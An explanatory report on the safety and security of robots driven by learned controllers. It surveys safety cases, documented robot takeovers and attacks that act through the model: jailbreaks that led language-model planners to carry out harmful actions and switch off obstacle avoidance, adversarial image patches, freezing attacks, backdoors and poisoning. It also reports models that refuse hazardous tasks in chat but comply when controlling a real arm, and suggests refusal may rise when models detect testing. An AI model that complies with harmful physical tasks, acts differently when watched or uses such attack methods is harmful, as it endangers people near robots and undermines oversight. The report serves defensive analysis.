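# Assuring the safety and security of robots with learned controllers

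## Safety, security and the learned controller

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in them under the control of a computer. For decades, most industrial robots repeated preprogrammed movements, usually behind a fence. Robot makers increasingly leave the choice of movement to a learned controller, which is a trained model whose output decides, directly or through a planner, how the machine moves. Developers train such a controller on examples of the task instead of writing its rules. As McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy*, this means that nobody defines its objectives directly.

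Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security is protection against deliberate interference with a system, though usage varies a little. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine national agencies led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines security in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For a robot, integrity usually matters most, because a falsified command can make it move.

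### From camera to motor

A robot arm bolted to a packing bench puts bottles into a crate while a worker within its reach fills the next one. Factories call an arm that shares space with people a collaborative robot, or cobot. The worker types the instruction "put the bottle in the crate".

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as cycling through sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. On the arm, a camera takes a picture and sensors in the joints report their angles. The learned controller takes in the picture, a written instruction and the joint angles, and outputs a row of numbers, such as the next target position for each joint. This kind of controller is called a vision-language-action model, and it handles understanding and deciding in a single network. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats RT-2 as the turning point for the approach. RT-2 handled robot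 actions as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) lists the same inputs and outputs for a current model as for the controller on the bench: text, images and joint readings go in, and robot actions come out as numerical values. Some systems add a planner. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that works out the steps of a job lasting several minutes and coordinates with a vision-language-action model to carry them out.

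A low-level motion controller turns the learned controller's numbers into a smooth path, and the motor drive, a piece of power electronics, feeds the motors the current they need to follow it. The arm's movement changes what the camera sees in its next picture, so errors can build on themselves. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, describe how a disturbed image leads to a wrong action, which changes the viewpoint used to choose the next action.

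Safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, work alongside this chain to prevent or reduce harm. Suppose the arm on the bench has four. A red button cuts the power to the drives. A speed limit compares the measured joint speed with a fixed maximum. A force limit stops the arm when it meets resistance, and a laser scanner at floor level triggers a lower speed limit when somebody steps close. All four act on the drives after the learned controller has issued its command, and none depends on recognising a bottle. Real robots have more safety functions. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* in the trade magazine Machine Design, the main international standard for industrial robots required only a few in its 2011 edition and more than 20 in its 2025 edition.

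A learned controller may also have learned to stop when a person comes near, which is useful but different from the scanner. Google DeepMind describes such a behaviour in its own models and adds, in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The learned stop depends on a model interpreting camera images, so an attacker who misleads the controller through the camera may also disable the stop. For its on-device model, the company recommends separate low-level controllers for collision-free motion and force control, plus hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

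### Faults and people

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm. On the bench, the obvious hazard is the arm moving fast while the worker's hand is in its path. For each hazard, the engineer assesses the severity and probability of the harm and weighs the two together as a risk. If the risk is too high, the engineer changes the design or adds a safety function. Many safety functions put the machine into a safe state, in which it no longer threatens harm. For the arm, that is normally a standstill, but a standstill is not safe if the arm is pressing a hand against the bench. Hazards also depend heavily on the setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could be physically the same in a retirement home and in a factory, with different hazards in each.

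Engineers can measure how often parts wear out and wires break, so probability has a fairly firm meaning here. Robot standards build on this by assigning each safety function a performance level, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the older robot standards required level d for every safety function, while the new ones list a default level for each. In ISO 13849-1, the underlying machinery standard, level d means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation on average.

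Security engineers start with an attacker who has a goal. A threat is a way someone could deliberately cause an unwanted state, such as the arm swinging at full speed while the worker leans over the crate. To carry it out, the attacker needs a motive, a vulnerability (a weakness such as a maintenance port with no password) and access to that vulnerability. Access might come from standing at the bench, from the factory network or from a job at the firm that supplies the software. Motives vary, and a dismissed employee, an extortion gang and a foreign intelligence service will spend different amounts of effort. Engineers cannot assign these factors a known failure rate, as they can for parts that wear out. The US standards institute NIST (2025) accordingly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning attacked.

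Safety and security engineers can interpret the same accident differently. If the controller overlooks an obstacle because of glare, Liu and colleagues count that as a safety failure. If it overlooks the obstacle because somebody has stuck a specially made pattern on it, they call the result a "security-induced safety failure". The worker's injury is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. A safety engineer wants an emergency stop that any passer-by can press, while a security engineer's instinct is to make everyone prove who they are before the machine obeys.

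Safety standards for robots grew out of the first way of thinking. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the industrial robot standard numbered ISO 10218-1, covers hazards in intended use and in misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Sabotage does not fit easily into either category. The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements but, according to a summary by the US standards body ANSI, only to the extent that cybersecurity applies to the safety of industrial robots.

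### What a clean record proves

Suppose the arm has packed a million bottles and never swung towards the worker. Under a standard statistical rule, after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If each bottle counts as an independent trial, that limit is three in a million.

The figure depends on where the trials came from. Let *D* be the distribution of situations that arise in normal work, and *F* the set of situations in which the controller fails. The million bottles put a limit on *p*, the probability that a situation drawn at random from *D* belongs to *F*. They cannot show that *F* is empty, and they provide little evidence about failures outside normal work. An attacker chooses situations instead of drawing them at random. Let *A* be the set of situations the attacker can bring about. If the attacker finds even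 one situation that is in both *A* and *F*, they can make the controller fail when they choose, however small *p* is. The arm's record remains good evidence about accidents, but to assess the risk of attack we need to know whether *A* and *F* overlap and how much work it takes to find the overlap, and we cannot learn either by packing more bottles.

NIST notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms currently have no security proofs like those that exist for some cryptography. Developers adopt many of the defences because they appear to work in practice, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

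The record is even weaker evidence if the attacker influenced how the model was made. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted before deployment, that appears only when a specific trigger is present. Liu and colleagues stress that good backdoors are optimised to keep performance on ordinary tasks high, so a careful attacker would have aimed for a clean test result.

Safety engineers often use redundancy, but it protects less well against attacks than against independent faults. If two sensors each miss a person once in a thousand times, and do so independently, both miss the same person once in a million times. That calculation doesn't hold under attack, because an attacker who has learned how to deceive the first sensor can probably deceive an identical second one in the same way.

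### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers often write one to persuade a regulator or a customer that a machine is acceptable. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Mohamad (2023), in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, notes that one automotive standard requires safety cases and a newer one calls for security assurance cases, and warns that experience with safety cases must be applied to security cases with care.

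The parts have fixed names. The claim is the statement the case is meant to justify, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough to justify it. Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records. The context states where and for what use the claim is meant to hold. An assumption is something the argument relies on without showing it to be true. Large cases split the main claim into smaller ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which applies the method to an AI system, every claim must either break down into subclaims or rest directly on evidence, with an argument explaining why that support is enough. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the case, and the case should answer it.

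For the arm, a very short safety case might read:

- Claim: the arm does not injure the worker by striking them.
- Argument: a blow injures only above a certain speed, and the scanner and speed limit keep the arm below that speed whenever somebody is within reach, whatever the learned controller commands.
- Evidence: measurements of impact force at the reduced speed, and tests of the scanner and the speed limit.
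- Context and assumption: the arm packs plastic bottles at this bench (context), and nobody changes the settings of the scanner or the speed limit without permission (assumption).

The safety case would be weaker if it relied on the controller having learned to avoid people, with the million bottles as evidence. CISA and its partner agencies warn against something close to this in industrial plants. They think AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because it may not be reliable enough even when no one is attacking it.

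### Three kinds of compromise

A learned controller is compromised if an attacker can change its actions by influencing its inputs, its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), its software or the computer it runs on. An attacker can do this in three main ways, which give them control of different parts of the machine.

An attacker can mislead the model by changing its inputs, such as the look of an object, the light on it, or the instruction, without altering the model or the computer it runs on. Liu and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, the attacker corrupts the signal, so the model gets a false picture. In the other, the picture is accurate but contains written words, on a label or a screen, that the model treats as an order. NIST uses the term "evasion" for attacks that alter a deployed model's inputs to change its predictions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng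 and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, traces how an error at this early stage, such as a misclassified object, leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action.

An attacker can also alter the model or its training data. NIST calls this poisoning, and it can happen long before the robot reaches the factory, at a data supplier or in a pre-trained model that the robot maker downloads. Backdoors fit both of the first two kinds of attack, since the attacker plants them in training and triggers them through the camera or the instruction. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by where the attacker first got in, so a backdoor belongs with the altered models.

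Finally, an attacker can take over the computer that runs the model. NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning mostly omits such attacks because NIST treats them as ordinary cybersecurity, but they may be the most serious kind for a robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) lists ten weaknesses across the layers of an embodied AI system and concludes that flaws outside the model can undermine safety even when the model behaves as designed.

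| Kind of compromise | What the attacker controls on the arm | What still works as built |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading the model through its inputs | What the camera records, or the instruction | The model, its computer, the motion controller, the drives, the safety functions |
| Altering the model or its training data | How the model responds, always or only when a trigger is present | The rest of the computer's software, the motion controller, the drives, the safety functions |
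| Taking over the host computer | The images before they reach the model, the model, and the commands after they leave it | Only what the host computer cannot reach or reconfigure |

Attacks can reach beyond the learned controller. An attacker standing at the bench may be able to deceive the laser scanner as well as the camera, and a tampered model file can carry malicious code that gives access to the whole computer. Research on attacks is uneven. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve cameras and other sensors, while the software and networks that carry messages inside a robot have been studied much less. They add that a count of papers measures research attention, not how often such attacks happen.

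A misled or altered controller can undermine the arm's short safety case by choosing the wrong object to pick up, even though the argument is meant to hold whatever the controller commands. If it grips a knife that someone left on the bench, the arm moves no faster than before, but the case no longer applies because the impact measurements were made for bottles. If the attacker controls the host computer, the case depends on the assumption in its last line. The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows safety components to be digital, including software, so the speed limit may well be a program with settings that another computer can change. If the host computer can change them, the test reports are still accurate for the arm as it was tested, but they no longer describe the arm in use.

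The less thorough case fails under all three because it relies entirely on the controller behaving well. Most real safety cases will fall between the two, with some claims that depend on the learned controller and some that do not. What can a safety case still claim once nobody can trust the controller's output?

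## Documented takeovers of robots

An attacker who takes over the computer that runs a robot can bypass the learned controller and send movement commands directly. Researchers have taken control of a factory arm, robot dogs, humanoids and vacuum cleaners, nearly always in tests. Publicly known attacks on robots without their owners' consent are much rarer.

"Takeover" covers different degrees of control. An attacker who gets into the owner's account can usually do only what the owner's phone app allows, so any limits built into the robot still apply. An attacker with root access has unrestricted control of one of the robot's computers and can replace any program on it, including one that enforces a speed limit.

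### A factory arm and some vacuum cleaners

In 2017, Davide Quarta and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, published a laboratory study of an ABB robot controller, the computer that drives a factory arm. They gained full control of it over a network. They could then make the arm stray slightly from its programmed path, which would produce faulty parts in a factory, and change what the operator's handheld panel displayed. The false display is the greater safety concern, because a worker who believes the motors are off may step inside the fence. ABB issued fixes after the researchers reported the flaws. The arm followed an ordinary written program rather than a learned controller, but the attack did not rely on this.

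CISA later issued a broader alert, *Robot Motion Servers*, about industrial robots that take movement instructions from another computer on the network. CISA warned that an attacker with network access and "extensive knowledge of industrial robotics" might partly control such a robot's movements, steal its data or disable some of its functions. In the alert, Trend Micro advised isolating these robots, possibly with a physical cable, so that only someone on site could send false data. The alert is directly relevant to learned controllers because the model often runs on a separate, more powerful computer that streams target positions to the arm.

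In the clearest case with real victims, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes in May 2024. Australia's ABC News reported that October that a Minnesota lawyer had heard racist abuse coming from his machine's speaker and found that somebody was using its camera and remote control. The abuse began again after he changed his password and restarted the machine. In Los Angeles, someone used the same model to chase the owner's dog around the house.

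Ecovacs attributed the Minnesota case to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites, and said it had found no breach of its own systems. But security researchers had already warned the company that an intruder could bypass the PIN protecting the camera. Ecovacs promised owners of the model a security update for November 2024. The intruders had roughly the same control as an owner over a light, slow-moving machine, and the reported harm was that they frightened and insulted people and looked around the living room.

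### Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids

Unitree, a Chinese company, sells robot dogs and humanoids that are cheap enough for researchers to buy and take apart. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, gives this as the main reason researchers concentrate on Unitree. The long list of known Unitree flaws is therefore weak evidence that its robots are less secure than other makers'.

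On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre made public a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi. The flaw gave an attacker within radio range root access to the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris said an attacker could also plant software that sends out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware, the robot's built-in software. If so, a robot that an attacker reached first might never receive the fix. The researchers also called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without anyone's help.

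Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May and, by their account, received no more replies after July. Nine days after they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". Makris was particularly concerned about Nottinghamshire Police in the UK, which had begun testing a Go2. He said the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to contact it. Mayoral-Vilches said that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real" and advised owners to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth.

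*Beyond Model Jailbreak* describes ten weaknesses in the Go2, an embodied AI system. The research team, from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong, examined the robot's radio links, phone app, cloud service, language model and hardware ports. Five weaknesses were in the wireless setup and network connections, three in the phone app and cloud accounts, and one in a hardware port. Only one was in the language model that lets people talk to the robot.

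Several of these weaknesses would give an attacker control of the robot's movement. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could get into the robot's computer, alter its control programs and disable its safety subsystems. A malicious app on the owner's phone could send the robot movement commands through Unitree's app. Someone who had been near an unclaimed robot could register it as their own, and a related weakness would let an attacker remove the rightful owner from the account. An attacker could use the hardware port to copy all of the robot's software and replace it with an altered version. The team calls all ten weaknesses previously undocumented, although those in the Bluetooth setup closely resemble what Makris and Finisterre described.

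The evidence on the language model is weaker. The robot refused inappropriate requests in English but went along with equivalent ones in Chinese, producing insults and unsafe talk. The team argues that the same inconsistency could cause unsafe movement wherever conversation determines the robot's actions. That is plausible, but the test they describe produced no unsafe movement.

In February 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) disclosed two further flaws in the Go2, each of which let an attacker run their own code on the robot. They are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2026-27509 and CVE-2026-27510. Laflamme and a fellow researcher, Ruikai, spent seven days attacking a Go2 they had bought together. They demonstrated one flaw on firmware version 1.1.7 and the other on the later 1.1.11, and made their access persistent in both cases.

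Six months later Laflamme turned to the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to get root access to the robot's "Locomotion PC", which controls its movement. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-76639 from a nearby network and CVE-2026-76640 from Bluetooth range. The Bluetooth attack originally also relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which would release a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. The same computer runs the robot's cameras and speakers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a British news site.

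Laflamme described this attack as wormable too, but tested its spread only between two robots in one room. The test shows that one G1 can infect another. It is little evidence of how far an infection would travel among robots that are switched off much of the time, run different firmware or rarely come near each other.

Unitree handled this report better than the one in 2025. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published on 27 August. The Hacker News reports that, after this change, an attacker using the cloud would need to already have either an account tied to the target robot or the robot's key. In late August, nobody had confirmed which version of the robot's own firmware, if any, contained a fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme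 has not checked. Laflamme praised Unitree's security team for its speed and received $6,700 in rewards for the work.

### Locking out the operator of a Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog made by Ghost Robotics. Its operator controls it from a tablet. Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published two advisories on it, each covering three flaws that outside researchers found.

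INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) gives its highest severity score, 9.2 out of 10, to CVE-2025-41108. An attacker could use this flaw to impersonate the robot's control tablet and gain full control of the robot, which accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network. CVE-2025-41109 would let someone who can plug a device into the robot access its internal network and monitor its data. CVE-2025-41110 would also give an attacker full control, and INCIBE warned that this flaw could lead to physical damage to the robot or its environment.

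INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published nine months later, describes flaws in a version of the controller app. Through CVE-2026-12989, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop without logging in. CVE-2026-12990 would let an attacker join a session unnoticed while the real operator was connected. Through CVE-2026-12991, an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

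INCIBE marks none of the six flaws as exploited. It wrote in both advisories that nobody had reported a solution, and Modern Robotics & A.I. repeated this for the 2026 flaws on 4 December.

Triggering someone else's emergency stop would usually be harmless, unless the robot is on a staircase or in the path of a vehicle. Locking out the operator is worse, because the operator cannot stop the robot from the tablet if the stop command travels over the link that the attacker has taken. A common precaution is to make a robot halt when it loses contact with its operator, but that may not help if the robot is still receiving valid commands from someone else. A safety case for such a robot could count the operator's tablet as a safety function only after showing that the link is secure.

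The severity scores are useful for deciding which flaw to fix first, but they do not estimate the risk to a person standing next to the robot. For all six flaws, the published ratings from which INCIBE calculated the scores include high effects on the robot itself and no effect on anything beyond it. Yet in its text on CVE-2025-41110, which it scored 7.0, the agency warns of damage to the robot's surroundings.

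### Many robots at once

The Unitree attacks mostly require the attacker to be near the robot, or at least on the same network. Two cases from 2026 involved the servers through which a manufacturer's robots communicate, so the attacker's distance from the robot hardly mattered.

Each of Shark's connected vacuum cleaners used a digital certificate to identify itself to cloud servers that the company rents from Amazon. A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that the certificates carried far too many permissions. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a certificate from one vacuum cleaner could be enough to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. In a test on two machines he had bought, the researcher used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with the right hardware, he could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

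He then spent a day watching one region's network traffic, in which over 1.5 million serial numbers of Shark machines appeared. Roughly 674,000 of these came with the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over those machines, but the count suggests how many homes the flaw might have reached from a single region. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, says it has "completely addressed" the problem, and the researcher dates the fix to 20 July 2026. The company made the change on its servers, so owners had nothing to install. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

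The other case involves Energize Lab's Eiliko robots, small toy companions that talk to their owners using a large language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Verge. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all active Eiliko robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children. To check Azdoufal's access, a reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes.

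Azdoufal could also change how the robots behaved. After he altered the memory of the reporter's toy and the way its language model responded, the toy called the reporter by the wrong name, claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash and said that the Earth is flat. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, and the toy advised against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. The company did not answer questions about the exposure, and in mid-October TechSpot reported no fix.

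Azdoufal changed one toy, with the reporter's cooperation. He said that an attacker could make similar changes across the whole fleet at the same time, though nobody has tried this. If he is right, safety engineers can't assume that attacks will affect machines one at a time, as they often can with wear and random faults. When a gripper wears out on one arm in a thousand, the other 999 keep working and the maker has time to investigate. An attacker who controls the maker's server could affect all thousand in the same minute, including any spare arm that the factory was relying on.

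### Counting the flaws

Individual cases cannot tell us how common such weaknesses are. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community opened to the public on 2 December 2026 goes some way towards an answer. The group, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, gathers published flaws in robots and drones and in related AI software. The group's first analysis uses data up to 16 November 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these figures:

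| What the group counted | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed records | 79.1% |
| Requiring someone to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed records | 0.7% |
| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 robot records | 65.5% |
| With confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 robot records | 49.8% |
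| Judged able to have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 robot records | 31.8% |

The 1,134 records include drones and AI software, and only 255 are specific to robots, so the 79.1% mostly reflects records that aren't specific to robots. The 65.5% is more informative here. An attacker who can reach a robot over a network can exploit about two thirds of the known robot flaws without a password or a careless owner.

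The figure for fixes probably somewhat understates how many flaws have been repaired. The group counts a flaw as fixed only when it has confirmed evidence, and makers may repair flaws without announcing it, or announce repairs that nobody checks, as with the G1's firmware. The corresponding share for AI software is 90%, but much of that software is open source, so anyone can see a repair. Still, a buyer has only about an even chance of learning from the public record whether a particular robot flaw has been fixed.

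The last row rests on the group's own judgement. The group stresses that its safety ratings are analysis and that the 81 records are not proven attacks. The security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and its connection with the group seems close. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the Robotic Hacking Community as a vendor-neutral program that the company supports. The Robotic Hacking Village, which shares the community's website, describes itself as organised by the researchers behind VicOne's own laboratory. VicOne has a commercial interest in robot makers worrying about security. That is a reason to treat the 31.8% with some caution until somebody without a stake has rated the same records. It gives little reason to doubt the counts, which others can check against public records.

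The database is also limited to flaws that someone looked for, found and published, and no rating can correct for that. The two INCIBE advisories account for six CVE numbers on a single product, and a cheap robot that many researchers own will have more records than an expensive one that few can get. None of the percentages estimates the chance that a given robot is vulnerable, let alone that anyone will attack it.

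### Where the learned model comes in

In most of these cases, the attacker did not need to know anything about machine learning. This is partly because the cases are all takeovers through software, networks and accounts, and researchers usually publish separately on attacks that mislead a robot through its camera or instructions. The Go2 study is better evidence, although it covers only one robot, because its team tested the model along with everything around it. Nine of the ten weaknesses they found were outside the model.

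But an attacker can bypass the model without tampering with it. On the packing arm, a target position sent by someone with root access has the same form as one from the model, so the arm carries it out unless a later component checks the movement. Training the model to ignore misleading stickers or refuse dangerous instructions does not prevent this.

How much protection remains after a takeover depends on which computer the attacker reached. The intruders who took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners used the remote control much as an owner would, so any limits the machines had presumably stayed in force. On the G1, Laflamme had root access to the computer that controls movement, and an attacker with that access also controls any limit that exists only as a program on that computer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* draws a similar lesson and recommends isolating the safety-critical route to the motors from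 higher-level and user-facing software.

The Eiliko toys were an exception. Azdoufal got in through the company's service and changed the model's memory and how it responded, and the model then produced the abuse itself. A robot with a language-model planner could have the same problem. An attacker who could alter the planner's stored notes about a home or workplace might not need to send any movement commands, because the robot would plan the movements from false information and carry them out with its usual skill.

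### Recorded injuries

None of the cases above involves a reported injury. Robots have killed people in accidents since at least 1979, but there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone injuring a person by taking over a robot through its software. Most of what we know comes from researchers who stopped once they had shown they had control. The Ecovacs intruders went further, but the robots they controlled were only vacuum cleaners.

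This is probably partly because attackers have had little to gain. Ordinary computer networks are easier to make money from, and until recently most robots strong enough to hurt people stood behind fences and were connected to factory networks. Both conditions may be changing as humanoids and robot dogs move into public places.

The record may also omit attacks. A hijacked arm that hits someone looks much like a faulty one, and an attacker with root access can delete the logs needed to tell them apart. Quarta and colleagues could also make the operator's panel display a false state, so a witness might honestly misreport what the robot was doing. An investigator who expects a mechanical or programming fault may well find one and not look for an attack.

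The absence of injuries is therefore weak evidence in a safety case, for the same reason that the arm's million well-packed bottles are. It shows that such attacks have been rare or unnoticed so far, but not what would happen if someone with a motive attacked a heavier machine. Outside robotics, someone has already deliberately targeted safety equipment, using the Triton malware that reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers in 2017.

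## Attacks that act through the learned model

An attacker who cannot break into any of a robot's computers may still be able to steer the robot through its instructions, its camera images or its model's training. If someone does this to the packing arm, the motion controller still receives target positions in the usual form, the drives follow them accurately, and no component reports a fault.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a safety survey, divides embodied AI systems into four layers. From bottom to top, they are sensors and motors; the operating system and messaging software; perception, planning and learned models; and cloud services, training data and updates. An attack through the model enters at the upper two layers or through sensor input, and does its damage at the bottom layer. The survey's central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where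 they began. Engineers who assess cybersecurity and functional safety separately can therefore miss how a failure in one leads to a failure in the other.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved whatever the study counted as success. In some studies, success means only that the task fails and the bottle never reaches the crate. In others, the robot must perform a different task or movement that the attacker chose, or do something that could hurt a person. A 90% success rate at making an arm drop bottles is weak evidence that the attacker could make it hit the worker.

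### Harmful instructions to a planner

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which extended automated jailbreaks from chatbots to robots. RoboPAIR adapts a chatbot attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request while another scores the target's answers. Its main addition is a check that the robot can execute the resulting plan.

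"Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots" reports tests of three systems on seven harmful actions each, with five attempts per action. The actions ranged from covert surveillance to colliding with a person. Given direct requests, NVIDIA's Dolphins driving model complied in 5 of 35 attempts, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner in 1, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog in 3. With RoboPAIR, the paper's automated jailbreaking method, each system complied in all 35. An attempt on the Go2 counted as a success only if the dog physically carried out the action, whereas Dolphins only had to produce a dangerous driving plan, with no vehicle involved.

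RoboPAIR's perfect score reflects the robots' vulnerability more than the strength of the attack, since two simpler, hand-written kinds of jailbreak succeeded in 30 to 35 of 35 attempts on every system. A safety function also gives little protection against a misled planner if the planner can turn it off. The team got the Go2's language model to switch off the robot dog's obstacle avoidance, after which the dog would walk into whatever was in front of it.

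Those planners are now several generations old. Newer general-purpose models can control a robot directly from camera images without training for the task. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models still refuse hazardous tasks when they control a robot. They gave seven 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same five tasks in text, in simulation and, for six of the models, on a real two-armed robot. One task was openly violent, with a doll as the victim. The other four sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as a pressurised can that would end up on a burner. They used little or no adversarial prompting.

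In text, the models refused 73% of requests. On the real robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials when commanding the gripper's position, and three of the models refused in 41% of 252 trials when commanding joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

The models' failure to recognise the objects, which was the most common failure in the real trials, can be only part of the explanation. In simulation, the models were also given a list of the objects. They refused three of the ordinary-sounding tasks in 172 of 210 samples when they only had to describe their plan in text, but never when they controlled the simulated arm. On the real robot, models went along with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models name these dangers in text.

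The study measured refusal in situations that could hurt someone. It did not measure injuries or how often the robot completed the dangerous action. Each task had only one wording, and a language model labelled the simulated trials. The authors think a model refuses more often when it detects that it is being tested, so refusal could be even rarer outside tests.

The 2026 models are not necessarily less safe than those of 2024, because the two studies tested different kinds of requests. Robey and colleagues' direct requests were openly harmful, and the three systems complied with 9 of 105. In the newer study, models refused the only openly violent task, stabbing a doll, in 70 of 118 real trials, but that task is less clearly wrong than running into a person. However, an attacker may now need very little. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes jailbreaks as requiring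 a lot of computation and significant access to the model. Neither obstacle matters if an ordinary request is enough to cause harm when the wrong object is on the table. A careless user could cause the same harm by accident.

### Altered images and objects

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movement, so it has no separate plan for an attacker to corrupt. An attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an image would shift its output most. The changes need not resemble anything a person would recognize.

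In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered input images to make models stop responding, whatever the user's instruction. They tested three open models on four sets of simulated tasks, changing each colour value in the image by no more than 4 steps out of 255. The attack worked on 95.4% of images for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two. The effect depended on the size of the change, and with a limit of one step the attack almost never worked on SpatialVLA.

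FreezeVLA measured whether the robot stops, so its results belong with task failures. A standstill is usually the safe state for the packing arm. FreezeVLA points out that stopping can be dangerous during surgery or in traffic, and that an operator may mistake a frozen robot for one on standby. Both concerns are reasonable, but the study did not test them and used no physical robot.

The attack also needs full access to the model and a way to alter its input images. Such small changes would probably be lost if the altered image were printed and captured by a real camera, so the attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the model. On many robots that would require control of the host computer, and an attacker with that control could send movement commands instead.

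An attacker can make a robot fail with a printed object, without altering the robot's software. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a printed patch in view of the camera above a real ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. This attack requires some internal information from the model and a view of the first part of the task.

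This is also a measure of task failure. In simulation, the patch typically changed the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees as soon as it appeared, and a sudden swerve beside a worker could be hazardous. But the study does not report forces or contact with people, so we cannot estimate from it how likely an injury would be.

The way researchers count failures can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In their simulated tests, Wang, Han and colleagues count every failed run as a success for the attacker. By that count, the patch on the real arm would score 88% and 92%, even though the arm failed 28% and 42% of the time without a patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports baseline failure rates for its simulated tests of OpenVLA, which failed 23.5% of the time without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. The study's adversarial patch, DURA, raised the failure rate to 100%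 when the attacker had full access to the model, and to 79.3–86.0% when the attacker could not see inside it.

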